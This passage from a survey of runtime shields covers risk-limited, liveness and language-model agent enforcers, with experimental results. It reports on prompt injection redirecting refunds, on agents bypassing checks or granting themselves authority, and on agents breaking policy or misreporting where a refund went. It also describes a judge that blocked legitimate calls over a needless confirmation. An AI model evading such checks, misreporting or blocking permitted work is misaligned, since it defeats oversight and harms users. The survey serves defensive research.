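No known algorithm computes a saturated shield directly for every model, so Heck and colleagues work towards one gradually. They start with a shield that permits only the safest actions and take a log of the controller's choices. For each logged choice, they calculate the highest total risk any controller could reach if the shield also permitted that choice. If that risk is within the limit, they add the choice to the shield.

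A useless risk early in the log can leave too little budget for a valuable one later, so an engineer may want to filter the log first.

The same method works without a log if the shield is updated only between runs. It blocks a risky choice the first time the controller proposes it and may permit it from the next run on. Updating the shield during a run breaks the guarantee. For example, the shield would give the budget to hot days on a hot day and to cold days on a cold day. Each version would be safe on its own, but a controller that always proposed the dangerous action would always be allowed to take it.

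The experiments used grid worlds and a power-management task, with controllers that ranged from reckless to random. Each entry in the table gives the probability of a violation, followed by the share of the controller's choices that the shield allowed. All three rows are for controllers that ignored safety:

| Task and limit | No shield | Absolute safety | Threshold shield | Shield built from a log |
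|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slippery corridor, 0.1 | 0.125 | 0; 2% | 0; 2% | 0.100; 20% |
| Power management, 0.05 | 0.479 | 0; 77% | 0.479; 100% | 0.050; 85% |
| Drone delivery, 0.2 | 0.240 | 0; 21% | 0.240; 100% | 0.200; 66% |

In these rows, the threshold shield either forbade all risk or did nothing, and the other results often followed the same pattern. This threshold limited how far an action's risk could exceed the lowest available risk. Another version permitted risks up to a fixed multiple of the lowest, but the lowest risk in these tasks was zero, so this version never permitted any risk.

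The logged shield did worse with a drone controller that chose at random. At a limit of 0.2, it allowed 72 percent of choices, while the threshold shield allowed 84 percent and still stayed within the limit. A random controller rarely repeats a history, so the log probably held little information the shield could use. A version that used only the current state allowed 81 percent.

The shields that updated themselves between runs handled more than 700 decisions per second, and none of the shields needed more than 500 megabytes of additional memory. In most tasks, 40,000 logged steps were enough to get close to the most permissive result. The safety guarantees assume that the model's probabilities are right, whereas a shield for absolute safety depends only on which outcomes are possible. If opening the tank's valve carried a risk of 0.16 instead of the modeled 0.08, a single opening would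 break the limit of 0.1.

### Permitting probabilities instead of actions

Under a risk limit, a yes-or-no mask may be too crude. After the first opening in the tank example, 0.02 of the day's budget remains. A second opening would cost 0.0736, so the controller can't open for certain, but it can open with a probability of up to 0.27. The permitted set then consists of probability distributions, and Heck and colleagues convert between the two positions accordingly:

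$$\sigma_{\text{pre}}(h) = \{\, d : \sigma_{\text{post}}(h,d) = d \,\}$$

$$\sigma_{\text{post}}(h,d) = \begin{cases} d & \text{if } d \in \sigma_{\text{pre}}(h) \\ d \text{ restricted to the safest actions} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

As with single actions, the pre-shield offers the distributions that the post-shield would leave unchanged. The replacement rule is new, and it removes all but the safest actions from a rejected distribution and rescales the probabilities of those that remain.

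With this replacement rule, the shield's position affects how much of the budget the controller can use. If the controller would open with a probability of 0.4, a post-shield rejects the whole distribution and makes the controller wait. Under a pre-shield, a controller that receives the limit could lower the probability to 0.27 and still open sometimes. But few controllers can take such a limit as input, because the usual masking software accepts only a yes or no for each action.

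A post-shield needs the controller's probabilities, but a black-box controller that outputs only one command doesn't provide them. The shield can instead treat each command as if the controller had chosen it with certainty. If the shield keeps every deterministic controller within the limit, it also keeps a random one within it, because a random controller is effectively a mixture of deterministic ones. But the shield would then block the second opening every time, even when the controller would have opened only one time in four.

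### When something good has to happen

A shield that only forbids unsafe actions may let a controller do nothing useful forever. In *Follow the STARs*, Anand, Nayak and colleagues (2026) give the example of a warehouse robot that must not drop a parcel but must eventually deliver it. The delivery requirement is a liveness property, meaning that something good must eventually happen.

Suppose the robot can either wait or deliver. No shield is maximally permissive here, as in the earlier example of a controller that must take one action at least once. Whatever number of waits a shield allows, another shield could allow one more, but a shield that always allows another wait never enforces a delivery.

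The designer therefore has to decide how long the controller may wait. Once that limit is reached, a pre-shield removes "wait" from the permitted set, and a post-shield replaces "wait" with "deliver".

Anand and colleagues make this change gradual. Their post-shield, called a STAR, receives the controller's action probabilities and adjusts them using a template computed from the model. The template marks some actions as unsafe and others as actions that the controller must eventually stop taking. It also lists groups of actions that the controller must keep using if it keeps returning to the states where they are available. "Deliver" would belong to such a group. If the controller gives action $a$ the probability $\mu(a)$, the shield computes

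$$\mu'(a) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } a \text{ is unsafe} \\ \mu(a) - \gamma n & \text{if the controller must eventually stop taking } a \\ \mu(a) + \gamma m & \text{if } a \text{ belongs to a required group} \end{cases}$$

and leaves other actions unchanged. Here $n$ counts how often the controller has taken $a$, and $m$ counts its visits to the relevant states since it last used the group. The enforcement parameter $\gamma$ sets how quickly the pressure grows. The shield then sets negative values to zero, rescales the rest to sum to one, removes any action whose probability is at or below a small threshold $\theta$, and rescales again.

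If the robot would wait with a probability of 0.9 and deliver with a probability of 0.1, and $\theta$ is 0.05, the probability of a delivery grows as follows:

| Earlier visits without a delivery | $\gamma$ = 0.01 | $\gamma$ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 12% | 55% |
| 10 | 18% | 85% |
| 34 | 33% | 100% |
| 1,700 | 100% | 100% |

The threshold is what eventually forces the action. Without it, the probability of waiting would shrink but never reach zero.

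Anand and colleagues prove that every run starting in the winning region meets the requirement, either in all cases or with probability one, depending on the template. As a substitute for minimal interference, they prove that for any chosen number of steps, a small enough $\gamma$ and $\theta$ make every sequence of that length almost as likely as it was without the shield, provided the sequence can still lead to success. An engineer can make the interference over the next thousand steps as small as desired, but progress then takes longer. The method needs to know which transitions are possible but not their probabilities. If a controller gave an unsafe action a probability of 1, the shield would have nothing left to rescale, so the engineer first adds a small probability to every action.

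### What the progress shield achieved

On 383 random grids, Anand and colleagues shielded a robot that had learned only to collect reward, and required it to keep returning to a certain region. Raising $\gamma$ made the visits more frequent but reduced the reward, especially when the region was far from the reward. Adding random moves to the policy instead of shielding it produced far fewer visits for a similar reward. In a cooking game with up to 2.2 million states, the shield was computed once, before deployment, in about an hour.

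The most striking result comes from a simulated lunar lander. The controller had learned to land safely anywhere, and the shield had to steer it to a pad at a random position. Over 200 starts, the outcomes were:

| Shield | Landed on the pad | Average steps to land there |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.5% | 5,868 |
| Safety only | 31% | 8,082 |
| Safety and progress | 87% | 4,650 |

The safety shield kept the lander inside the area and off the ground outside the pad. It did not bring the lander closer to the pad, which may be why the successful landings took longer.

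The lander has no proven guarantee. Its shield was based on a 60-by-60 grid model in which each engine command moves the lander by one cell, whereas the simulation has eight continuous dimensions, including speed and tilt. The experiment shows that a crude model can be good enough to guide a competent controller, but 87 percent, reached with a well-chosen $\gamma$, is far from a guarantee.

### Switching to a backup when progress stops

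A simpler remedy is a timer. *PA-SaR* (Dimša, Grouev and colleagues, 2026) tests one on a simulated search-and-rescue robot that has 500 steps to find six victims in a building with spreading fire. A post-shield checks each move of a learned controller and replaces unsafe ones with moves from a backup controller, which plans several steps ahead and allows for the robot being pushed into a neighbouring cell. A second version adds the timer, and the backup takes over permanently if the robot goes 40 steps without seeing a new cell.

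| Controller | Found all victims | Collisions per run | Time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned, no shield | 43% | 117.7 | 12 ms |
| Learned, with shield | 30% | 0 | 40 ms |
| Learned, with shield and timer | 40% | 0 | 53 ms |
| Backup alone | 36% | 0 | 129 ms |
| Planner without allowance for pushes | 94% | 0.2 | 274 ms |

Each figure is an average over 250 maps. Collisions include only those with walls and victims, because the experiment's software didn't count contact with fire.

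The shield replaced about 37 percent of the learned controller's moves and lowered its success rate from 43 to 30 percent. Adding the timer recovered most of that loss, but the backup then supplied about 65 percent of all moves. The success rate with the timer was not significantly different from that of the backup alone or the learned controller without a shield. The main benefit over the backup alone was speed.

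Unlike the STAR shield, the timer has no proof of progress. It forces a change of controller, but the backup can also get stuck, and many runs still ended at the deadline. Dimša and colleagues tested only one setting of the timer, so it is unclear whether 20 or 80 steps would have worked better. The planner's 94 percent suggests that caution was the real obstacle. The maps had wide corridors without hazardous terrain, so allowing for pushes may have ruled out many useful moves. But the two planners also predicted the fire differently, and the experiment didn't separate the effect of this difference from the effect of caution.

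### A wrong or outdated model

Everything a shield enforces comes from its model. If a car's brakes are weaker than the model assumes, a pre-shield offers dangerous actions and a post-shield forwards them. A wrong model can cause an accident that the controller would have avoided, because a pre-shield may withhold the only safe action and a post-shield may replace it.

When a shield fails, the outcome probably depends more on the controller's training than on the shield's position. A controller trained under either kind of shield may not have learned to avoid accidents, but one that learned to avoid them before someone added a post-shield may still do so.

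Stolz, Lüntzel and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping Shielded Data-Driven Controllers Safe Under System Evolution via Model Consistency*, measured the effect of outdated values on a simulated vehicle that drives to a goal among ten obstacles. Their post-shield keeps the distance to each obstacle above the braking distance, which is

$$\frac{m\,v^2}{2F}$$

for a vehicle of mass $m$ approaching at speed $v$ with braking force $F$. The controllers trained with a mass of 1 and a braking force of 2, so at a speed of 2 the shield expected to need a distance of 1. If wear halves the braking force, the vehicle really needs a distance of 2, and the shield intervenes too late.

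Stolz and colleagues varied the braking force from 0.5 to 3.5 and the mass from 0.4 to 1.6, and tested five controllers for 100 runs at each setting. When the shield kept the old values, collisions occurred mainly with weak brakes or a heavy vehicle. Updating the shield with the new values eliminated the collisions. The corrected shield intervened more often when the brakes were weak. When they were strong, it restricted the controller less and the vehicle reached its goal more often. Retraining the controller as well made little difference in many settings, which they attribute partly to the simplicity of the task.

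A post-shield can log its interventions, and a rising count is a reason to inspect the system, but it doesn't prove that something is wrong. In these tests, a lighter vehicle or stronger acceleration led to more interventions, although the vehicle did as well as before or better. The method passes known changes on to the shield but doesn't detect wear, so someone still has to measure the brakes.

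### Learning the model during operation

*Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* lets the shield use such measurements directly. In this framework, Feng, Zhu and colleagues (2025) have an expert prove the shield safe for a whole range of models, and the shield narrows the range while it runs. One example is a train that must stop before a certain point. Its real acceleration is $\theta u + \varphi$, where $u$ is the commanded acceleration and $\theta$ and $\varphi$ are unknown constants. If the strongest braking command is $B$, the shield counts on a braking rate of only

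$$\underline{\theta} B - \overline{\varphi}$$

where $\underline{\theta}$ is the lowest value that $\theta$ might have and $\overline{\varphi}$ the highest value that $\varphi$ might have.

Suppose a train is travelling at 20 metres per second, with $B$ = 1 metre per second squared. If we know only that $\theta$ is at least 0.8 and $\varphi$ is at most 0.1, the guaranteed braking rate is 0.7 metres per second squared, and the shield must reserve 286 metres for stopping. If measurements raise the first bound to 0.95 and lower the second to 0.02, the guaranteed rate rises to 0.93 and the reserve falls to 215 metres. The shield then permits the train to accelerate in places where it previously had to brake.

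Feng and colleagues require that better knowledge can only make the shield more permissive, so a measurement never turns a safe state into an unsafe one. Because the measurements are noisy, the final guarantee holds only with high probability. In the train example, it also relies on $\theta$ and $\varphi$ staying the same. If the brakes wear out, a bound that was correct last month may now be too optimistic. Stolz and colleagues studied this situation.

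Starting without any model gives a much weaker guarantee. In *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments*, Waga, Castellano and colleagues (2022) had a pre-shield build its model from the learner's own experience. The shield blocks actions that led to trouble before and actions that look similar. It permits actions it has no information about, because forbidding them would prevent the learner from exploring. The shield considerably reduced the number of violations in training, but it can't rule them out.

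### Rules that change

The safety requirements may change even if the model is correct, for example when a robot discovers a new obstacle. Solving the whole safety game again takes time, and preparing a shield for every possible arrangement of obstacles is infeasible, because a map of 400 cells, any of which may be blocked, has $2^{400}$ arrangements.

In *Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications*, Corsi and colleagues instead prepare one shield per cell, 400 in all. When the robot sees which cells are blocked, the program keeps only the actions that all the corresponding shields permit. But two shields may both permit driving straight ahead into a spot where one permits only a left turn and the other only a right turn, which leaves the robot with no permitted action. The program therefore removes actions that could lead to such dead ends, and repeats this until no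 such actions remain.

The result is exactly the shield a full computation would have produced from the same model. The method works because each prepared shield is maximally permissive, so no useful action is missing from the start. Shields with a risk limit don't have this property, so the method doesn't apply to them directly.

Preparation took between 3 and 19 minutes, depending on the grid. Adapting to new obstacles took from a fraction of a second to a few seconds per step, up to five times faster than starting again. But the simulated robot chose an action every 0.1 seconds, so a real robot would need a faster computer, a coarser grid or more time between actions.

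The templates behind the STAR shields can also be combined during operation, so Anand and colleagues can add a new goal to a running shield or mark an action as unavailable when a motor fails. Their guarantee still holds if the system can meet all the goals together from its current state. No shield can avoid this condition. For example, if someone lowers the tank's limit from 99 litres to 90 while it holds 95, the tank has already broken the new rule.

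### Seeing only part of the environment

When the system's exact state is uncertain, for example because the reading of the tank's level is inexact, a shield that permits only actions that are safe in every possible state may have none to permit. Two possible states may each have a safe action without having one in common. The designer therefore has to plan for this uncertainty from the start.

A shield for a robot with short-range sensors depends on what it assumes about places the robot hasn't seen. Corsi and colleagues treat everything beyond sensor range as an obstacle. At each step, the shield must be able to keep the robot safe forever within the area it can see. If no such shield exists for the next view, the robot keeps using the previous one, which is still valid because the obstacles don't move. Corsi and colleagues prove that the robot then always has a safe action. The method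 doesn't guarantee progress, and the robot sometimes got stuck in simulations.

The search-and-rescue robot makes the opposite assumption, treating unseen cells as free until it scans them. This makes exploration easier, but Dimša and colleagues state that neither their shield nor its backup can guarantee safety in the real environment. They also tested how one of their planners performed with errors in its hazardous-terrain readings, which range from 0 to 1. With errors of up to 0.2, it had no collisions with walls or victims in 250 runs. With errors of up to 0.4, it had such collisions in nine.

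The controller may also have more information than the shield. In the experiments by Corsi and colleagues, the learned controller had the entire map, while the shield had information only about the robot's immediate surroundings. The shield could therefore block a move that the full map indicated was safe. This can happen whether the shield is placed before or after the controller, unless the shield also receives the map.

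## Placing the enforcer around a language-model agent

A language-model agent carries out a task by calling tools, which are functions such as "look up an order" or "refund a purchase". The model writes each call as text containing the tool's name and arguments. A surrounding program, called the runtime, reads this text, runs the tool and adds the result to the model's input. In the terms used so far, the agent is the controller, a tool call is an action, and the databases and services behind the tools are the environment.

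A shield can act at three points. It can withhold some tools from the model, mask tokens (the pieces of words that a model produces one at a time) while the model is writing a call, or intercept the finished call before the runtime executes it. Withholding and masking act before the choice, like a pre-shield, and interception acts after it, like a post-shield.

### One refund at three points

*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a shop whose written policy has two rules. The agent must identify the customer before doing anything else, and a refund must go to the original payment method or to an existing gift card. In one test case, a customer who paid by credit card wants the refund sent to a PayPal account. The model Claude Sonnet 4.5 tried to send it there, although its instructions included the policy.

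Withholding tools handles the first rule well. Until the agent has identified the customer, the runtime lists only the tools for finding customers. *ToolChoiceConfusion* (2026) builds such lists by recording what information each tool requires and produces. The second rule is harder because the model needs the refund tool for legitimate refunds, but can also use it to name the PayPal account as the destination. A programmer could offer a narrower version of the tool that accepts only the original card or a gift card.

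A language model can try to call a tool it was never shown by writing the tool's name. *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) therefore combines withholding with interception. Its gateway determines what the user's request justifies, hides all tools outside that scope, and checks every call. If the user asks for a summary of some records, the gateway hides the export tool and rejects any call to it. If the user asks to delete record 123, the gateway shows the delete tool but rejects a call to delete record 124.

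With token masking, the model writes the refund call as usual until it reaches the payment argument, where the mask sets to zero the probability of every token that leads to the PayPal account. With interception, the model writes the whole call, including the PayPal account. The shield then compares the account with the shop's record of the order and, because they don't match, does not run the tool.

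All three methods depend on the rule being correct. Kamath and colleagues permit a refund if the payment method matches the order or if its identifier contains the text "gift_card". The policy requires an existing gift card in the customer's account. Their rule omits that condition, though they call it a faithful translation of the policy, and on its own it would also permit a refund to a stranger's card. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) shows the danger with an exchange in which text hidden in a tool's output directs the agent to an attacker's gift card. Its rules check that the card is on the account and that the customer has confirmed the exchange.

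### A permitted set that nobody can list

The tank's shield could list its permitted actions because there were only two or three. A language-model agent has too many possible tool calls to list, since a refund call contains an order number, a selection of items and a payment identifier, and an email tool accepts any text. A shield can instead test whether a proposed call meets a condition that defines the permitted calls. This suits a post-shield, which has to classify only the proposed call. A constraint solver, a program that searches for values satisfying logical and arithmetic conditions, can also find a permitted call without listing them all.

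A token mask avoids the list by dividing one large choice into many small ones. At each token, it has to check whether a permitted call can still follow. *Flexible and Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding* (2025) points out that tokens do not line up with the units of a formal language, so one token may cover part of a tool's name or run across several units. If "book_flight" is forbidden and "book_train" is permitted, the mask must allow the shared beginning and act only where the names diverge. Some rules also relate one argument to another or to a database record, and if a record is involved, the shield has to look it up while the model is still writing.

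### What masking requires and what it distorts

The mask changes the model's probabilities before the runtime draws the next token, so the shield needs access to the probabilities of every possible token. Kamath and colleagues point out that commercial providers don't expose all of these, so they built two versions of their system. With open-weight models, the system checks a call as the model writes it and can go back to a single argument. With closed models, it waits for the complete call and asks for another if the call breaks a rule.

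The second version is a post-shield that samples another action from the agent when it rejects one. It still enforced every rule in the tests. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the share of runs that complied with the policy rose from 77.4 to 100 percent, and the share of tasks completed in compliance rose from 71.8 to 75.2 percent.

Masking one token at a time can also change what the model would otherwise have written. Suppose the agent would start a refund call with probability 0.8 and a transfer to a human employee with probability 0.2. Once it has started a refund, it names PayPal with probability 0.95 and the credit card with probability 0.05. Only the refund to PayPal is forbidden:

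| Complete call | No shield | Token mask | Drawing whole calls again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refund to PayPal | 0.76 | 0 | 0 |
| Refund to credit card | 0.04 | 0.80 | 0.17 |
| Transfer to an employee | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.83 |

The mask lets the model start a refund because a permitted refund exists. It then removes PayPal, leaving only the credit card, so the agent usually makes a refund the customer did not ask for. Redrawing the whole call until it is permitted keeps the original ratio between the two permitted calls and takes about four draws on average. The two methods give the same probabilities for a single choice, but they differ here because the mask acts on parts of an action.

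*The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives a more extreme case. A model writes five binary digits, with all 32 strings equally likely, and the only valid strings are 00000 and the sixteen that start with 1. Each valid string should have a probability of 1/17. Under a token mask, the model still starts with 0 half the time and can then only continue with zeros, so 00000 gets a probability of 1/2.

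The exact correction multiplies each token's probability by the chance that the model, without the enforcer, would then finish a valid string. That chance is 1/16 after a 0 and 1 after a 1. The weights for the first digit become 1/32 and 1/2, which rescale to probabilities of 1/17 and 16/17.

Computing this chance exactly is infeasible for real models, so Özgü and colleagues train a small program to estimate it from 1,000 unmasked outputs. Averaged over their test grammars, this method reduced the distortion by a factor of four to five and took at most 1.25 times as long as plain masking. They tested it on database queries and logical formulas. A refund policy would be harder to handle because whether a call is valid also depends on the customer's records.

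### Refusing a call or rewriting it

The tank's shield must send some command to the valve every second. A shop's database can usually wait, so a shield can refuse a call, return an explanation and let the agent propose another call. In effect, the shield replaces the refused call with no action, and the explanation is a new observation for the agent. The agent makes the final choice, as it does under a pre-shield, but only after the shield has refused a call.

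Alternatively, the shield could overwrite the action, as an ordinary post-shield does, by changing "PayPal" to "credit card" and running the refund. This saves a round, but the customer never agreed to the change, and the agent may report that the money is going to PayPal.

Sankar and colleagues developed a more careful form of overwriting. Their program searches for a similar call that meets the designer's written conditions for preserving the user's intent, and proves that the policy permits it. If an account has spent 60 units of its 100-unit budget and the agent proposes to spend 70 more, the program can reduce the 70 to 40, provided the task allows a smaller amount. It found such a repair for 88 of 252 recorded refusals caused by argument values, typically in 2 milliseconds, but no agent has yet run with the repairs switched on. *AgentTrust* (Yang, 2026) instead suggests a safer command,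 which the agent can accept or ignore.

Sankar and colleagues also measured how much it helps to explain a refusal. Five Qwen models worked through customer-service tasks, first with refusals that said only that the call had not run, then with refusals that named the broken rule and gave a hint. With explanations, blocked calls fell from 983 to 719, and the actions the agents recovered rose from 34 to 48. Task success rose from 68.9 to 70.9 percent, compared with 72.7 percent without a shield. The largest model's success rate fell from 75.9 to 71.2 percent with explanations. Each task ran only once per condition, so differences of this size may be due to chance.

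In the negotiation tests of *Organizational Control Layer* (2026), a rejected draft went back to the same model for one revision. In 42 of 50 episodes, the model recovered and reached a valid agreement.

### What a refusal guarantees and what it costs

Refusal preserves the safety guarantee because a forbidden call never runs, however often the agent proposes it. For the guarantee to hold, according to Sankar and colleagues, the shield must see the true state of the environment, and every consequential call must pass through the shield. Their agents executed at least 33 forbidden calls without the shield and none with it.

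The guarantee doesn't cover finishing the task, because an agent may keep proposing forbidden calls until it runs out of time. Refusing a call is safe only when doing nothing is safe, and doing nothing isn't safe if a patient needs evacuation within the hour.

A strict shield can also make an agent much less useful. In a second test, Sankar and colleagues let agents read data but not change it. The success rate of direct prompt injection, in which an attacker's instructions take over the agent, fell from 57.9 to 5.9 percent. But success on legitimate tasks fell from 53.1 to 12.5 percent, because many of them required changing data.

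Checking a call takes little time compared with the model's work. The rule-based checks in this section's examples take between a few microseconds and 30 milliseconds, while a small model that reasons before it acts can take ten seconds to write one call. Most of the delay from a refusal therefore comes from the extra round in which the model reads the explanation and tries again.

### MENTOR: order, duties and two ways to deliver them

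*MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) extends STAR shields from learned policies to agents that follow a written manual. Its example is a manual for business travel. The agent must check the distance before booking anything, may not book flights under 500 kilometres, and may book business class only if the traveller has an urgent reason and no economy seat is available.

Three language models turn the manual into formal rules. The first translates it into formulas. The second writes sample sequences of calls and labels each as compliant or not. An ordinary program compares the formulas' results with the labels and returns every disagreement to the first model, which can revise a formula or dispute a label. The third model resolves any remaining disagreements. The process repeats until the formulas and labels agree or it reaches a limit. Agreement doesn't prove that the rules are right,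 since both models could misread the same sentence of the manual in the same way.

The rule about distance becomes

$$\neg(\text{train} \vee \text{flight}) \;W\; \text{checked}$$

where $W$ means "until, if ever", so there is no booking before a distance check. The shield tracks each route separately, and a check for Toronto to Chicago does not permit a booking to Montreal. A second formula, $F(\text{train booked} \vee \text{flight booked})$, requires a successful booking eventually. Until that happens, the booking is an open duty.

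MENTOR uses these formulas to compute a game and, as with the STAR shields, a template. In each state of the game, the template marks which tools are unsafe and which make progress on an open duty. The call "done", which ends the task, is unsafe while a duty is open. A constraint solver checks the tools' arguments separately. Tasks and many tool results are in ordinary language, so another language model, the labeler, first converts them into fixed categories such as "at least 500 km".

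The verdicts reach the agent in one of two ways. The "prompt shield" refuses an unsafe call, quotes the rule and suggests a permitted call, such as the same flight in economy class. After a permitted call, it reminds the agent of its open duties. The "token shield" masks unsafe names and values. It also boosts tokens that make progress, and the boost grows over time, like the one the STAR shields give to required actions. Because the token shield masks each argument separately, it can let an unsafe combination through, so it also checks the finished call.

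Anand and colleagues ran every task five times and counted it as solved only if all five runs succeeded. On the benchmark AgentOrca, both shields helped all four open-weight models. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved:

| Model | Bank: none | Bank: prompt | Bank: token | Health: none | Health: prompt | Health: token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0 | 76 | 43 | 0 | 85 | 59 |
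| Qwen3 8B | 37 | 80 | 63 | 23 | 92 | 79 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 33 | 80 | 67 | 15 | 82 | 74 |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 82 | 90 | 84 | 87 | 92 | 90 |

The prompt shield did better in every case here. On a second benchmark, MANTRA, Llama did better with the token shield in all four domains, by 42 percent to 9 percent in one of them. In a task from that domain, Llama had to check an inventory before giving a patient food. The prompt shield blocked its attempt to give the patient milk and returned advice to check the inventory first, but Llama tried to give the milk again. Under the token shield, Llama could not write that call, and it checked the inventory and gave the patient cheese. A model that doesn't follow advice may therefore need a restriction before it chooses an action, although Llama followed the advice well enough on AgentOrca.

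The token shield also led to more calls. In MANTRA's retail domain, the four models proposed 3 to 10 calls per task without a shield, 5 to 10 with the prompt shield and 9 to 23 with the token shield.

Two small commercial models, GPT-5.4 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, improved by 3 to 27 percentage points with the prompt shield. Other guards often left agents stuck. DynaGuard, which uses a language model as a judge, blocked 50 calls in a row on one task for lack of a confirmation that the manual did not require.

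These results have several limitations. The paper prints two different figures for unshielded Qwen3 in the same MANTRA domain, 45 and 28 percent, so smaller gains on that benchmark may not be reliable. On MANTRA, the shield stops refusing "done" after 25 calls, so an agent can finish with duties still open. In the retail domain, every shielded agent solved fewer than half of the tasks. In one domain, replacing GPT-4.1 as the labeler with open-weight models that had no special training cut the share of tasks solved in all three runs from about 80 percent to below 10 percent, though a small model trained on GPT-4.1's labels reached 60 to 68 percent.

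*PolicyGuide* (2026) also tracks open requests and guides the agent through the required steps. It reports that the share of tasks solved in all four runs rose by an average of 20 points.

### Rules about place, time and content

A tool call can be harmless alone but forbidden because of earlier calls. Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents*, give the example of an agent that plans medical evacuations. The agent requests the protective medical marking for an aircraft, plans a route across the front line, adds ammunition to the notes on the cargo list and then sends the aircraft across. Only the last call completes the violation. To catch it, the shield needs the aircraft's position, the history of the marking and the text of the notes. The shield applies each call to a copy of the simulated world,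 checks the result and executes the call only if it finds no violation.

Kekatos and colleagues tested Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters as the agent, running 12 episodes per condition. When an attacker's instruction was present, the agent reached the forbidden state in 6 of 12 unshielded episodes and in none of the shielded ones. With so few episodes, the true failure rate under the shield could still be as high as 24 percent.

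The shield refused more calls in benign episodes (an average of 4.6) than in episodes with an injected instruction (2.4), even though there was less to prevent in the benign ones. Only one of the 12 benign episodes run without the shield violated a rule. The agent could plan around the shield's refusals, but each one required another attempt.

A larger comparison measured the shield's overhead more precisely. It replaced the language model with a deterministic planner that ignored the rules until a refusal identified the kind of rule it had broken. Over 400 episodes, the shield reduced the violation rate from 77 percent to zero and the delivery rate for the casualty's record from 100 to 85 percent. The planner recovered in 80.5 percent of the 308 episodes with a refusal. In the rest, no permitted facility was within reach, so giving up was correct. The shield added a median of two tool calls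 and one planning round. A language model may need more, because this planner had a programmed response to each kind of refusal.

Kekatos and colleagues also attacked their own shield and found two gaps. Three tools could put a record in a forbidden place without passing the location check, and the agent could grant itself the authority that a rule required. They closed both gaps and added a test that tries every tool that can place a record. A refund agent could have the same problems if it can issue store credit through an unchecked tool or record the customer's confirmation itself.

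### Simulating a call before admitting it

*SiLR* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that start in a state that already breaks the rules, such as a power grid with overloaded lines. If no single action can fix every violation, a shield that allows only actions leading to a safe state would block every first step.

SiLR runs each proposed call on a copy of a grid simulator. It admits the call if no new line becomes overloaded and no existing overload grows by more than a small tolerance. Otherwise, the agent may propose another call, with a limit of three proposals per step. A check takes 17.5 to 30 milliseconds.

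Comparing only the total overload is simpler, but it can hide a dangerous increase on one line. If two lines are each overloaded by 10 units and an action changes the overloads to 19 and 0.1, the total falls from 20 to 19.1 even though one line is much worse. SiLR rejects this action. In three difficult scenarios, SiLR recovered the grid in all 21 episodes, compared with 9 for the best shield that used the total and none for the shield that demanded full recovery at once. The gap between SiLR and the shield that used the total was proportionally smaller over all 24 scenarios, where they recovered the grid in 120 and 96 of 120 episodes, respectively.

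The tolerance of about 5 percent per step can compound, so an overload could in theory grow by 48 percent over the eight steps of an episode without the enforcer rejecting any calls. The method also needs a simulator that predicts the result exactly. A grid operator has one, and a shop could test a refund on a copy of its database, but it couldn't use that copy to predict how a customer will answer an email.

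### What computed shields have that these lack

The shields of Kamath, Sankar, Kekatos and their colleagues check only whether the next call breaks a rule, given the history, whereas a shield computed from a game also looks ahead. Checking the next call is enough for many office policies. If every rule only forbids calls and the agent may always stop, no permitted call can make a later violation unavoidable. A shield needs to look ahead when the agent has duties or deadlines, or when the environment can break a rule by itself.

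Kekatos and colleagues acknowledge that their shield can't express a duty such as bringing a casualty to a surgeon. They accept this as a limitation of their design, in which no later event can overturn a verdict. Zhou and colleagues' method looks one step ahead and does not guarantee recovery, which depends on what the agent proposes. They say a longer search would require a backup policy or a prediction of future states. They examined 689 grid states with two kinds of violation and found an admissible route to recovery from every one.

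MENTOR solves a game derived from the manual, but the game contains no model of how the booking system behaves. It also covers only the tools, while the solver checks the arguments. The game can therefore count a booking as progress even when the solver would reject the agent's arguments.

A larger difference is where the rules come from. An engineer can measure the tank's inflow and correct the model, but cannot measure whether a formula captures what a manual's author meant. Anand and colleagues reply that translating text into formulas is hard even for experts, that no perfect method exists and that their loop should improve as language models do. Sankar and colleagues had people review and correct their 45 rules, and describe their guarantee as relative to the reviewed rules. Kekatos and colleagues argue that military users buy finished models they cannot retrain, so they can control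 only the interface between the agent and its tools.

That interface doesn't include what the agent tells people. A shielded agent can send a refund to the right card and still tell the customer that it went to PayPal. Anand and colleagues say this makes MENTOR unsuited to tasks that require interaction with humans, and they leave that extension to future work.
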